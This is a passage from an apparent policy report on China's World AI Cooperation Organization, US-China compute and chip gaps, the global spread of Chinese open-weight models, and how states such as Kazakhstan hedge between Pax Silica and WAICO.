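Chinese supporters present WAICO as the opposite of a bloc. Guangming Daily wrote that China was building a stage while certain countries built "digital high walls" and small circles. Xu (2025), a commentary published by the state broadcaster CGTN days after Li's proposal, called it a pivotal step as divisions over technology deepened. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance strengthens China's claim that WAICO supports the UN, although it is outside the UN system.

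Critics mostly accept that WAICO is open but worry about what members will adopt after joining. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), predicts that WAICO will make China's approach to AI governance seem normal. Members could then promote that approach in older and more influential organizations. CEIAS adds that China prefers UN processes run by governments to those that also give companies and civil society a role.

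This could happen without any pressure from Beijing. Suppose a WAICO working group drafts a scheme for rating the risks of AI models, and Chinese experts do most of the work because few other members have many AI experts. A member that needs a national AI law copies the scheme. Chinese suppliers already comply with it, so they can sell there immediately, while American companies have to adapt. That member's government then has a reason to support the same scheme at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, where each country has one vote. The 38 WAICO members would have about a fifth of the votes.

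Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University said WAICO could give China a "first-mover advantage" in new AI markets, according to Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*. Hao also warned that the resulting influence might increase friction with Pax Silica, because Western countries could see it as an attempt to export Chinese standards or create a separate technological sphere.

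The standards' political content is another concern. Chinese officials say that AI should stay under human control, which appeals to people who fear losing control of it. Chatham House argues that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, which polices the internet. A standard for "controllable" AI could therefore require both safety tests and censorship, and some member governments might like it because of the censorship.

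The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026) describes the aim as uniting developing countries around a Chinese vision of AI governance. Ukraine is at war with Russia, one of WAICO's founders, so the service has a motive to describe WAICO as a rival camp. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road but leaves open whether members will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards.

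For now WAICO is a forum rather than a bloc, since a member such as Kazakhstan can also belong to Pax Silica. Shared standards could still gradually divide the world's AI markets if systems built for one side became expensive to sell to the other. This is a forecast, but a reasonable one, because Ma Zhaoxu named technical guidelines as WAICO's first task.

### Whether an American move provoked it

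Li proposed WAICO almost five months before the State Department launched Pax Silica, so Pax Silica can't have caused the proposal. Trump's AI Action Plan is a more plausible trigger. He published it on July 23, 2025, three days before Li spoke, and it called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international organizations.

China is unlikely to have invented the organization in the three days after the Action Plan, since Ma could already describe its first tasks and who could join, and Li presented a 13-point governance plan at the same conference. Beijing could have prepared its response in advance, because Trump had ordered the Action Plan in January. But the conference takes place every July, and a Chinese premier would probably have announced something there whatever Washington did.

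The timing was similar in 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, one day after the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. He announced it at a Belt and Road forum that Beijing had planned long before. The timing in both cases is more likely coincidence than a habit of retaliation, because Beijing seems to save its announcements for large conferences, and Washington acts against Chinese technology so often that some American measure usually comes shortly before one.

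Wrong dates can also create a false connection. China Policy mistakenly dates the American plan to July 2026, the month WAICO was founded.

Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, and the documents that followed the initiative support his view. China followed it with the 2024 UN resolution and a plan for training people in developing countries, then with the 2025 Action Plan. According to the Caixin Global summary, the WAICO effort sped up after China and Zambia promoted AI training at UN headquarters. SESEC also sees WAICO as the product of years of work on an alternative to existing rules. It calls WAICO a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly Western governments founded in 2020 without China. If that exclusion provoked China, it took five years to propose WAICO in response, about as long as the Soviet Union took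 to respond to NATO with the Warsaw Pact.

So the timing rules out Pax Silica as the cause of these Chinese initiatives, but not American policy in general. The 2022 chip controls came before all of them and gave Beijing a reason to seek partners in the developing world, though ambition would have given it a reason too. Xi's speech in Gyeongju, where he promoted WAICO, slightly favors ambition. Two days earlier he had met Trump, and the two governments had agreed to suspend their latest trade restrictions. A government acting mainly from fear should have felt less urgency after that. But this is thin evidence, because it is a single speech about a proposal that was already public.

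### Whether Pax Silica changed it

Pax Silica could still have changed a plan that was already under way. WAICO went from proposal to signing in just under a year, compared with about 20 months for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed in October 2013. But a bank's members have to agree on how much capital each pays in, whereas WAICO seems to require little of its members. WAICO also had an obvious deadline, since Li had announced the project at one World AI Conference and the signing took place on the eve of the next.

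CGTN (2026) reported in June 2026 that the government was "accelerating" the work. Pax Silica had begun six months earlier, but the signing was only a month away, when any host would have been hurrying. China was also in no special hurry to ratify, by the standard of another organization it was founding, a mediation body in Hong Kong. It ratified that body's convention four weeks after signing in 2025, but took just under four months for WAICO, which Guangming Daily described as responding with the fastest possible action.

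There is no sign that Beijing turned WAICO toward security in response to Pax Silica, although the original proposal was so vague that changes would be hard to detect. An agreement designed to answer Pax Silica should mention the minerals, chips and data centers that Pax Silica is meant to secure, but the functions that SESEC and RCC list don't include supply chains. Tokayev did argue in Shanghai that AI governance had to cover the whole supply chain, starting with semiconductors. WAICO also keeps the two features that Ma described in July 2025, open membership and common technical guidelines.

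Pax Silica may have had more effect on who joined WAICO. India and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, joined Pax Silica months before the WAICO signing and did not join WAICO. India has quarrels with China and might have stayed out anyway. The Emirates are a better example because they trade heavily with China and have spent years trying to become a center for AI, so WAICO would otherwise have been an easy group to join.

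WAICO's growth has also slowed. It gained eight members in the last two days of July and only one between then and November 9. The warning letter that the State Department drafted in August may have worked, or the governments that wanted to join may have already done so. Either way, there is no evidence that American pressure has driven more states toward Beijing. Ratifications will be a better measure of commitment than signatures, and as of November 9 the foreign ministry had announced only China's.

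## What a Chinese-led coalition could contribute to building AGI

If Beijing wanted to turn WAICO or a smaller group of friendly states into a rival AGI project, it would need the same inputs as an allied consortium. China already has plenty of electricity and researchers. Its main shortage is advanced chips, which likely partners such as Russia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Brazil don't design or make.

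### Chips and the machines that make them

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal in computing power to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic suppliers now have more than half of the Chinese market.

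Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside a processor and feeds it data. Much of its recent output used memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

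Factory space for the processors themselves is less scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, of which Huawei would need at most 20,000. But Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Export controls keep the best lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China, and Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own before 2030.

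So the countries that could relieve China's shortage are South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. All but Taiwan are founders in MacAskill's plan.

### Power, money, people and materials

China generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice the American total. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030. ARI's *The Weakest Link* suggests that China's energy base and central planning may put it in a better position than the United States to expand.

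For now, though, the United States has more data center capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that it will have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026, against a little over 24 in China. These figures cover data centers of every kind, and Chinese ones do less AI work per gigawatt. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. The site has up to 286 megawatts for computing equipment, about 30% of the power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, but only about 7% of its computing capacity. China has enough electricity to run data centers this inefficiently, so Russian gas or Kazakh uranium would do little to close the gap.

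Money is a bigger constraint. Alibaba plans to spend just over $53 billion over three years, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a Chinese plan to invest $532 billion in computing over five years. Even if that figure is right, it averages about $106 billion a year, less than a sixth of what the four American companies planned for 2026. Chinese companies also earn less. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

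China comes closest to matching the United States in researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, although 47% had earned their first degree in China. Dan Wang explains in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs attract Chinese researchers with higher salaries and much more computing power. The chip shortage therefore also causes China to lose some of its researchers.

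Data gives neither side much of an advantage, because most of what developers use to train frontier models is already public. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that middle powers pool specialized data and share the work of cleaning and labeling it. China's partners could do the same with medical records or texts in their own languages. That would make Chinese products more useful in those countries, but it probably wouldn't bring AGI much closer.

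| Input | China | Likely partners | Allied side | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, by location | About 10% of the world total | Part of the 18% outside China and the US | 72% in the US, plus part of the same 18% | Since 2022; Epoch AI |
| New AI chips | Huawei: 880,000 H100-equivalents | Almost none | Nvidia: 23 million H100-equivalents | 2026; Epoch AI |
| Advanced chip factories | SMIC: 60,000 wafers a month | None | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip | 2026; SemiAnalysis (2025 forecast) and Stanford HAI |
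| Data-center capacity | Over 24 gigawatts | About 2 in Latin America; no separate figure for the rest | 56 in the US | End of 2026; Everlyn and colleagues |
| Electricity used by data centers | 25% of the world total | Part of the remaining 15% | 45% in the US, 15% in Europe | 2024; IEA |
| Investment | Alibaba: $53 billion over three years | Gulf state funds with several trillion dollars in assets | Four US companies: $650 billion in one year | Plans as of 2026; Brookings |
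| Top AI researchers | 28% | Few | 42% in the US | 2022; MacroPolo |
| Refining of rare earths for magnets | About 90% | Little refining, but large copper, cobalt and uranium mines | Little | 2024; IEA |

### What each partner would add

Russia has excellent mathematicians and programmers, but many left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and those who stayed have few good chips. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models as of August 2026. Russia's intelligence services might help an AGI project more than its AI researchers would, since stolen model weights could save China years of work, although China also has capable spies.

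Central Asian and African mines would add even less. AI chips contain only small amounts of most of the minerals they use, and China already refines many of these minerals, so China can usually buy the ore without forming a bloc. Minerals are more useful to Beijing for hurting a consortium than for building AGI. If African and Central Asian producers sold only to China, the allies would find it harder to open their own refineries, one of the aims of Pax Silica. To take part, Kazakhstan would have to give up its Western customers.

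Partners would also bring customers. But even if sales to them doubled the revenue of China's six leading AI firms, the six would still earn only about a fifth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Southeast Asia may be the most important exception. Chinese companies can legally rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks Alibaba and ByteDance have gotten Nvidia's chips mainly this way. It says rented computing power is more than enough to train frontier models. The region may also be a smuggling route. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. Its median estimate for smuggling by all routes through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total computing power and as much as Huawei will make in nine months of 2026. That total doesn't include rented chips, according to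 Epoch's report on chip smuggling.

Malaysia is also a major center for packaging chips, meaning assembling finished pieces of silicon into a working unit. Huawei needs help with this because it plans to make up for SMIC's weaker transistors partly by putting more silicon into each package. But foreign companies such as Intel own much of the Malaysian industry, and they could hardly work for Huawei's AI program while Washington was trying to stop that program.

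The Gulf states are the other strong exception. They have money and energy, and they build quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large AI data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States. That estimate doesn't account for the war in Iran, which has disrupted Emirati ports and raised insurance costs. CNAS (2025) recommended building data centers with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to stop the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power, so it evidently thought they could build on a large scale.

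If the Gulf states sided with China, their money could pay for Chinese memory and chip factories. Those factories might matter a great deal by the mid-2030s, but would probably come too late if AGI arrives before 2030. The Gulf's data centers run on American chips that China can't make, so they would be useful sooner, unless Washington found a way to disable them.

Washington would certainly stop sending new American chips to any country that joined a Chinese bloc. If partners with 3% of the world's AI computing power joined, the bloc would start with 13%, a substantial gain over China's 10% alone. But Stanford HAI found that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued and the partners got no more American chips, their share would fall to about 0.9% after one year and 0.3% after two.

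China's partners are therefore most useful to Chinese AI companies while those partners stay on good terms with the United States. While Malaysia deals with both sides, it can rent out Nvidia's latest chips to Chinese companies, at least until Washington forbids it. If it joined an anti-American bloc, it could offer China only data center sites and electricity, which China already has, and a vote in international organizations.

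### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Most estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind American ones, despite China's limited computing power. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared benchmark scores on December 3 and found the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available American models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Wang estimates that American labs lead by six to nine months overall. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

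This is partly because national totals exaggerate the difference between individual labs. Avi Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Much of the American total serves customers or belongs to companies that don't build frontier models. At Stanford HAI's growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a ninefold lead equals log 9 / log 3.3, or about 1.8 years of growth, while a 3.5-fold lead equals only about one year.

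Extra computing power also speeds up research less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold lead makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power. Chinese labs also don't have to repeat all the research, because they can learn from published work and the outputs of American models, and skip experiments that failed elsewhere. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any one training run. China can still gather enough chips for a few excellent models, but it has fewer left to run them at scale or try risky ideas.

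Released models may also understate the American lead. Parrack mentions that OpenAI canceled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, and Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese labs may be holding models back too, but their shortage of chips makes it less likely that those models are far ahead of their public ones. The gap between unreleased systems matters most in a race to AGI, and nobody outside the labs can measure it well.

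The computing gap may matter more as AI takes over AI research. Developers can then use extra chips to run more AI systems that do research, while a country with fewer chips has to choose between research and serving customers. Parrack thinks the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China even if both had equally good models, but also warns that the lead is close to illusory if China can steal the model weights.

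### How pooling would change the ratio

The United States has 7.2 times as much AI computing power as China, according to Epoch AI's estimate of where chips are located. If every other country joined the American side, the ratio would be 9 to 1. By the square-root rule, the added computing power would make research only about 12% faster than in the United States alone. If every other country joined China, the ratio would fall to 2.6 to 1, but this is very unlikely, since the other countries include Japan and all of Europe.

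China could gain much more by pooling its own developers' chips. If four labs of the size Parrack describes combined their chips, they would have slightly more computing power than a leading American lab. The government could also take chips from companies that don't train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the world has many such chips, though other users would have to give them up. Beijing could do this without any foreign government's consent, whereas foreign partners would expect a share of the results and might leak secrets. A rival AGI project would therefore almost certainly be a Chinese national one, perhaps with a coalition attached for diplomacy and sales.

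An allied consortium would counter this mainly by combining American labs, since the allies have few chips to contribute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana, and that South Korea has no known major cluster. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only about 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2031, compared with 15% for China. Allies would also be slow to build more data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the time from approval to first operation at 34 months in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Placing half of the project's data centers abroad, as MacAskill proposes, could easily delay it by a year.

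The allies can keep China's total down. Nvidia's output is now about 25 times Huawei's. If no South Korean memory reached Huawei, directly or indirectly, the ratio could approach 100 to 1 by 2028, a far bigger change than the allies could make by contributing their own data centers. Beijing would also have more reason to resist this cutoff than any other part of the consortium.

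## Chinese open-weight models as an informal coalition

Chinese AI models have spread much further than China's AI diplomacy. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on their own computers and retrain them for a particular job. This requires no agreement between governments. Developers in South Korea and the United States, which both belong to Pax Silica, build on these models. China might therefore gain a large following without founding a bloc.

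### How influence spreads without a treaty

In late 2025, Singapore's national AI program released Sea-Lion v4, a model designed to work well in Southeast Asian languages and built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). After a project like this, the engineers know how Qwen behaves, their software and test data fit it, and the next Qwen model is probably the easiest upgrade. If they publish their adapted version, other developers have another reason to start from Qwen.

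Researchers add to this effect. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in research papers that used a single model family. Many people who learned on those models will presumably keep using them at work.

Some Chinese scholars hope that the spread of China's open-weight models will also spread Chinese rules. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Zhang Huibin, a law professor who expects countries that adopt the models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and thinks it will persuade countries better than exporting rules alone.

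The companies also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. A product director at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, said the company had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there wouldn't accept a paid service run from China. Beijing supports open weights partly because China is short of chips. If foreigners run and improve the models on their own hardware, China gains influence without using much computing power.

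### How far the models have spread

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, the tracked Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and the American ones had 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million. DeepSeek had reached 128 million in January, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million by late May.

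Other counts are much higher. According to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to mid-August, while Google had 418 million in 2026 and Meta 227 million. China's industry ministry puts total downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion, as 人民日报 reported. Lambert and Brand's figure for Qwen in February was 154 million, and six months at that rate would total less than a billion. The totals evidently depend heavily on who counts and how, though all of these sources put China ahead.

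Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Automated testing systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of customers may count as a single download. On Hugging Face, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Few downloads are therefore of the large models that matter most for AGI.

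Derivative models, which developers make by adapting an existing model, are better evidence because making one takes work. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times the number for all of Meta's models. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Alibaba's own figure is over 300,000.

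A third measure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study in which Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. DeepSeek does better here than in downloads, with 31% of the traffic to leading open models in January 2026. But OpenRouter's figures leave out requests that customers send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so the Chinese share of all AI use is probably much lower.

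The best regional figures come from South Korea, an American ally and one of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% used a Chinese model as their base and 35.9% an American one (Ma 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023. Cheung and Wang also describe quick uptake in Africa and Latin America, though comparable figures are harder to find.

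### Use inside the United States

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it.

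IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the three companies in the investigation use Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's. Composer 2's origin became public only when an outside developer recognized the underlying model, so nobody can be sure how many other American products contain Chinese models.

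American developers also adapt Chinese models and publish the results. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters released by Americans in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese ones. Nvidia and AMD published many models adapted to run well on their own chips.

The chairs warn of long-term dependence, but their evidence is mixed. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

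### Whether the users form a bloc

Using Qwen doesn't make Airbnb part of a Chinese-led bloc, because members of a bloc limit their cooperation with a rival group and Airbnb's use of the model doesn't do that. Airbnb has made Beijing no promises, and Alibaba can't switch off a model that runs on Airbnb's own servers. Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that Alibaba must obey Chinese intelligence law. But that law doesn't give Beijing direct control over a copy of Qwen in California.

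Developers have also switched models before. Lambert and Brand found that European, American and Chinese models each had more than half of downloads and new derivatives at different times since late 2023. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% by February 2026, while the share of Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% to 69% in about two years. Alibaba may lose developers as Meta did. These figures cover new projects, though, and companies with working products usually switch more slowly.

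Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, thinks the real dependence could form around the models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) compares them to the telecom network that the Chinese company ZTE built in Ethiopia after 2006 with $1.5 billion of credit. Ethiopia took the deal to keep control of its own telecoms, but later had to split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. Sharma argues that a country that relies on Chinese models will similarly need the next release more than the files it has already downloaded.

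Cloud services, licenses and chips create further ties. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business, and Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. DeepSeek has released a model in a data format designed for future Chinese chips, and chips from eight Chinese companies could run its latest model on the day it came out. Foreign governments that bought Chinese models, cloud services and chips together would find it much harder to switch away from them.

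So far there is little sign of this on a large scale. Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted it within a day under American pressure. Huawei doesn't make enough AI chips for China, let alone for a group of partner countries. Sharma herself calls the present dependence shallow, since moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days. She also notes that the developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately used both American and Chinese base models.

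Chinese models can also influence their users' political views. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) argues that the Communist Party's information controls are built into Chinese models and spread with them. A tutoring program built on Qwen could therefore give students Beijing's account of Taiwan without its developer intending it. Developers can retrain a model to change its answers, but they first have to notice the problem. This influence could gradually make foreign opinion friendlier to China, but it would not commit any government to share chips with China or stay out of a consortium.

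For now, these users are more like customers than allies. Beijing could still benefit from them in a dispute, because companies that save money with Chinese models will lobby against restricting those models. When the Trump administration showed signs in July 2026 that it might ban the most advanced Chinese models (Axios, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026), Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 230 other companies and organizations in a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

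### Dividing chips but not models

The economist García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that Pax Silica and WAICO could divide the world's AI hardware but not its models. Governments can count chips and stop shipments, and Pax Silica helps its members coordinate this. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and a government would have to police every developer to stop its use. She adds that capabilities leak through distillation, which is very hard to detect.

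Her argument explains why Chinese models are common in countries that belong to an American-led coalition. It also suggests that the two groups would remain connected even if their governments wanted to separate. But hardware limits what people can do with a leaked model. A small company can download Kimi K3 for free but may be unable to afford the chips to run it for many customers. A country under a chip embargo would have the same problem on a larger scale.

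The argument also applies less well to AGI than to today's products. Weights spread freely only if the developer publishes them, and distillation requires access to a model's answers. A consortium that kept its best system in guarded data centers and sold no access to it would leak much less, unless spies stole the weights. MacAskill's plan would sell outsiders access to some models, so Chinese developers could still train their own models on those models' answers.

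### What a consortium would change

Closing off the best Western models would probably raise demand for open Chinese ones. Washington briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, then predicted that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models at the margin. Emily Weinstein, another former Commerce official, worried about a "Huawei model on steroids", in which developing countries rely on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems.

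Japan, by contrast, first suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defenses (Fortune, 2026). Customers could still choose another American supplier because only one company's models were affected. A consortium that controlled all frontier training among its members would remove that choice. An outsider such as Brazil would have to accept the consortium's terms, use an older Western model or go to China.

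The size of this shift would depend on what customers need. Airbnb already uses Qwen for routine work even though it can buy any American model, so a consortium wouldn't change its position much. The new demand would come from governments and companies that want the strongest systems and can't get them. 凤凰网 reports that Chinese open models do almost as well as closed ones at software engineering but far worse on a test of scientific work. They would therefore suit customers who need software engineering better than those who need scientific work.

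Extra users would help China's diplomacy more than its AGI effort. Many would pay nothing, and those who run the models offline would send no data back. Some would pay, though, and Sharma says Moonshot's revenue from its paid service reportedly tripled after the company released Kimi K3. Outside developers would also find faults and publish improvements, but the consortium could copy those as easily as Alibaba could.

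Advocates of a consortium could reduce the shift by publishing good open models below the frontier. American companies have begun to compete again, with popular releases from Nvidia, Meta and Thinking Machines in the fall of 2026. Since developers quickly abandoned Meta's models for Qwen, a better American model at a similar price might win many of them back. The consortium would give up little of its lead, because Chinese labs already have models of that quality.

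### Whether Beijing will keep the models open

Alibaba has released the weights of most of its Qwen models, but it kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access instead. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports of a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about revenue. Keeping a model closed can therefore be an ordinary business decision, and doesn't show that Beijing is forming a bloc.

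The government's own discussions are more significant. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* says the talks covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offenses. According to Quartz (2026), they were alarmed that Anthropic's Mythos model could find weaknesses in Chinese software, so American progress may have been one reason for the talks.

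In May, the legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed a tiered scheme for regulating open models at a Supreme People's Court roundtable. Developers of basic open models would only have to register them. More advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and those most important to national security would generally stay closed. As of August, this was still a proposal. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *People's Daily* called the world's largest open model by number of parameters, so the July talks had evidently not stopped such releases.

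Limits on open release would let Beijing choose who gets its best models. At present it can't reward WAICO members with models that Americans can also download. If it supplied advanced models to friendly states and withheld them from members of Pax Silica, the friendly states would have something to lose by leaving, and China would have the beginnings of a real bloc. The middle tier of Chen's scheme would allow this, since officials could approve exports to one country and refuse them to another. If Beijing instead kept its best models entirely at home, its partners would have to use older ones, and the policy would look more like preparation for a national project.

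Either policy would hurt Beijing diplomatically. Semafor notes that limits could undermine Beijing's claim that its open models help poorer countries develop. The limits also wouldn't affect copies already abroad, so Beijing would gain leverage only as those models became outdated.

A consortium would give Beijing reasons both to keep publishing model weights and to stop. Foreign demand would make open models more useful to its diplomacy, but the consortium could study every Chinese release while publishing nothing itself. A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing currently poses little risk to China, because only the United States has enough chips to use the weights in a threatening way, and it already has stronger models. That reasoning would fail if a Chinese lab discovered something the consortium lacked. Beijing would then have to choose between foreign goodwill and keeping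 the discovery secret, and it would probably choose secrecy if it had come to see AGI as decisive.

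## States that deal with both sides

Many countries use both Chinese and American AI, and few of their governments want to give up either. Political scientists call this hedging. In a 2008 study of Malaysia and Singapore, the Malaysian scholar Cheng-Chwee Kuik defined it as offsetting risks, when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain, by pursuing several policies that counteract one another. For example, a government might welcome Chinese investment while training with the American navy. If relations with one power go badly, the other relationship limits the damage.

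Hedging has a downside, because neither power fully trusts a partner that also deals with its rival. Suppose a state's American ties are worth 10 to it and its Chinese ties 6, and keeping both loses it 2 in trust and missed deals. It gets 14 by hedging and 10 by choosing the United States. Choosing would become the better option only if Washington raised the loss from hedging above 6, the value of the weaker relationship. In *US-China AI Competition*, Hass (2025) similarly advises Southeast Asian governments against siding exclusively with one power. He thinks being caught in the middle is uncomfortable, but that choosing a side would be dangerous and leave them with fewer options.

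WAICO would become a bloc only if its members limited their ties with the United States, so a lot depends on whether states that deal with both sides can keep doing so.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on June 25, 2026, and three weeks later Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the World AI Conference and opened his speech in Mandarin, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

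Kazakhstan has long experience balancing larger powers against each other. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes how the country uses China to hedge against Russia, and leans toward Turkey, the EU, the United States and others to hedge against both. It has less experience managing the rivalry between China and the United States. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and its government hopes AI can become an export industry too.

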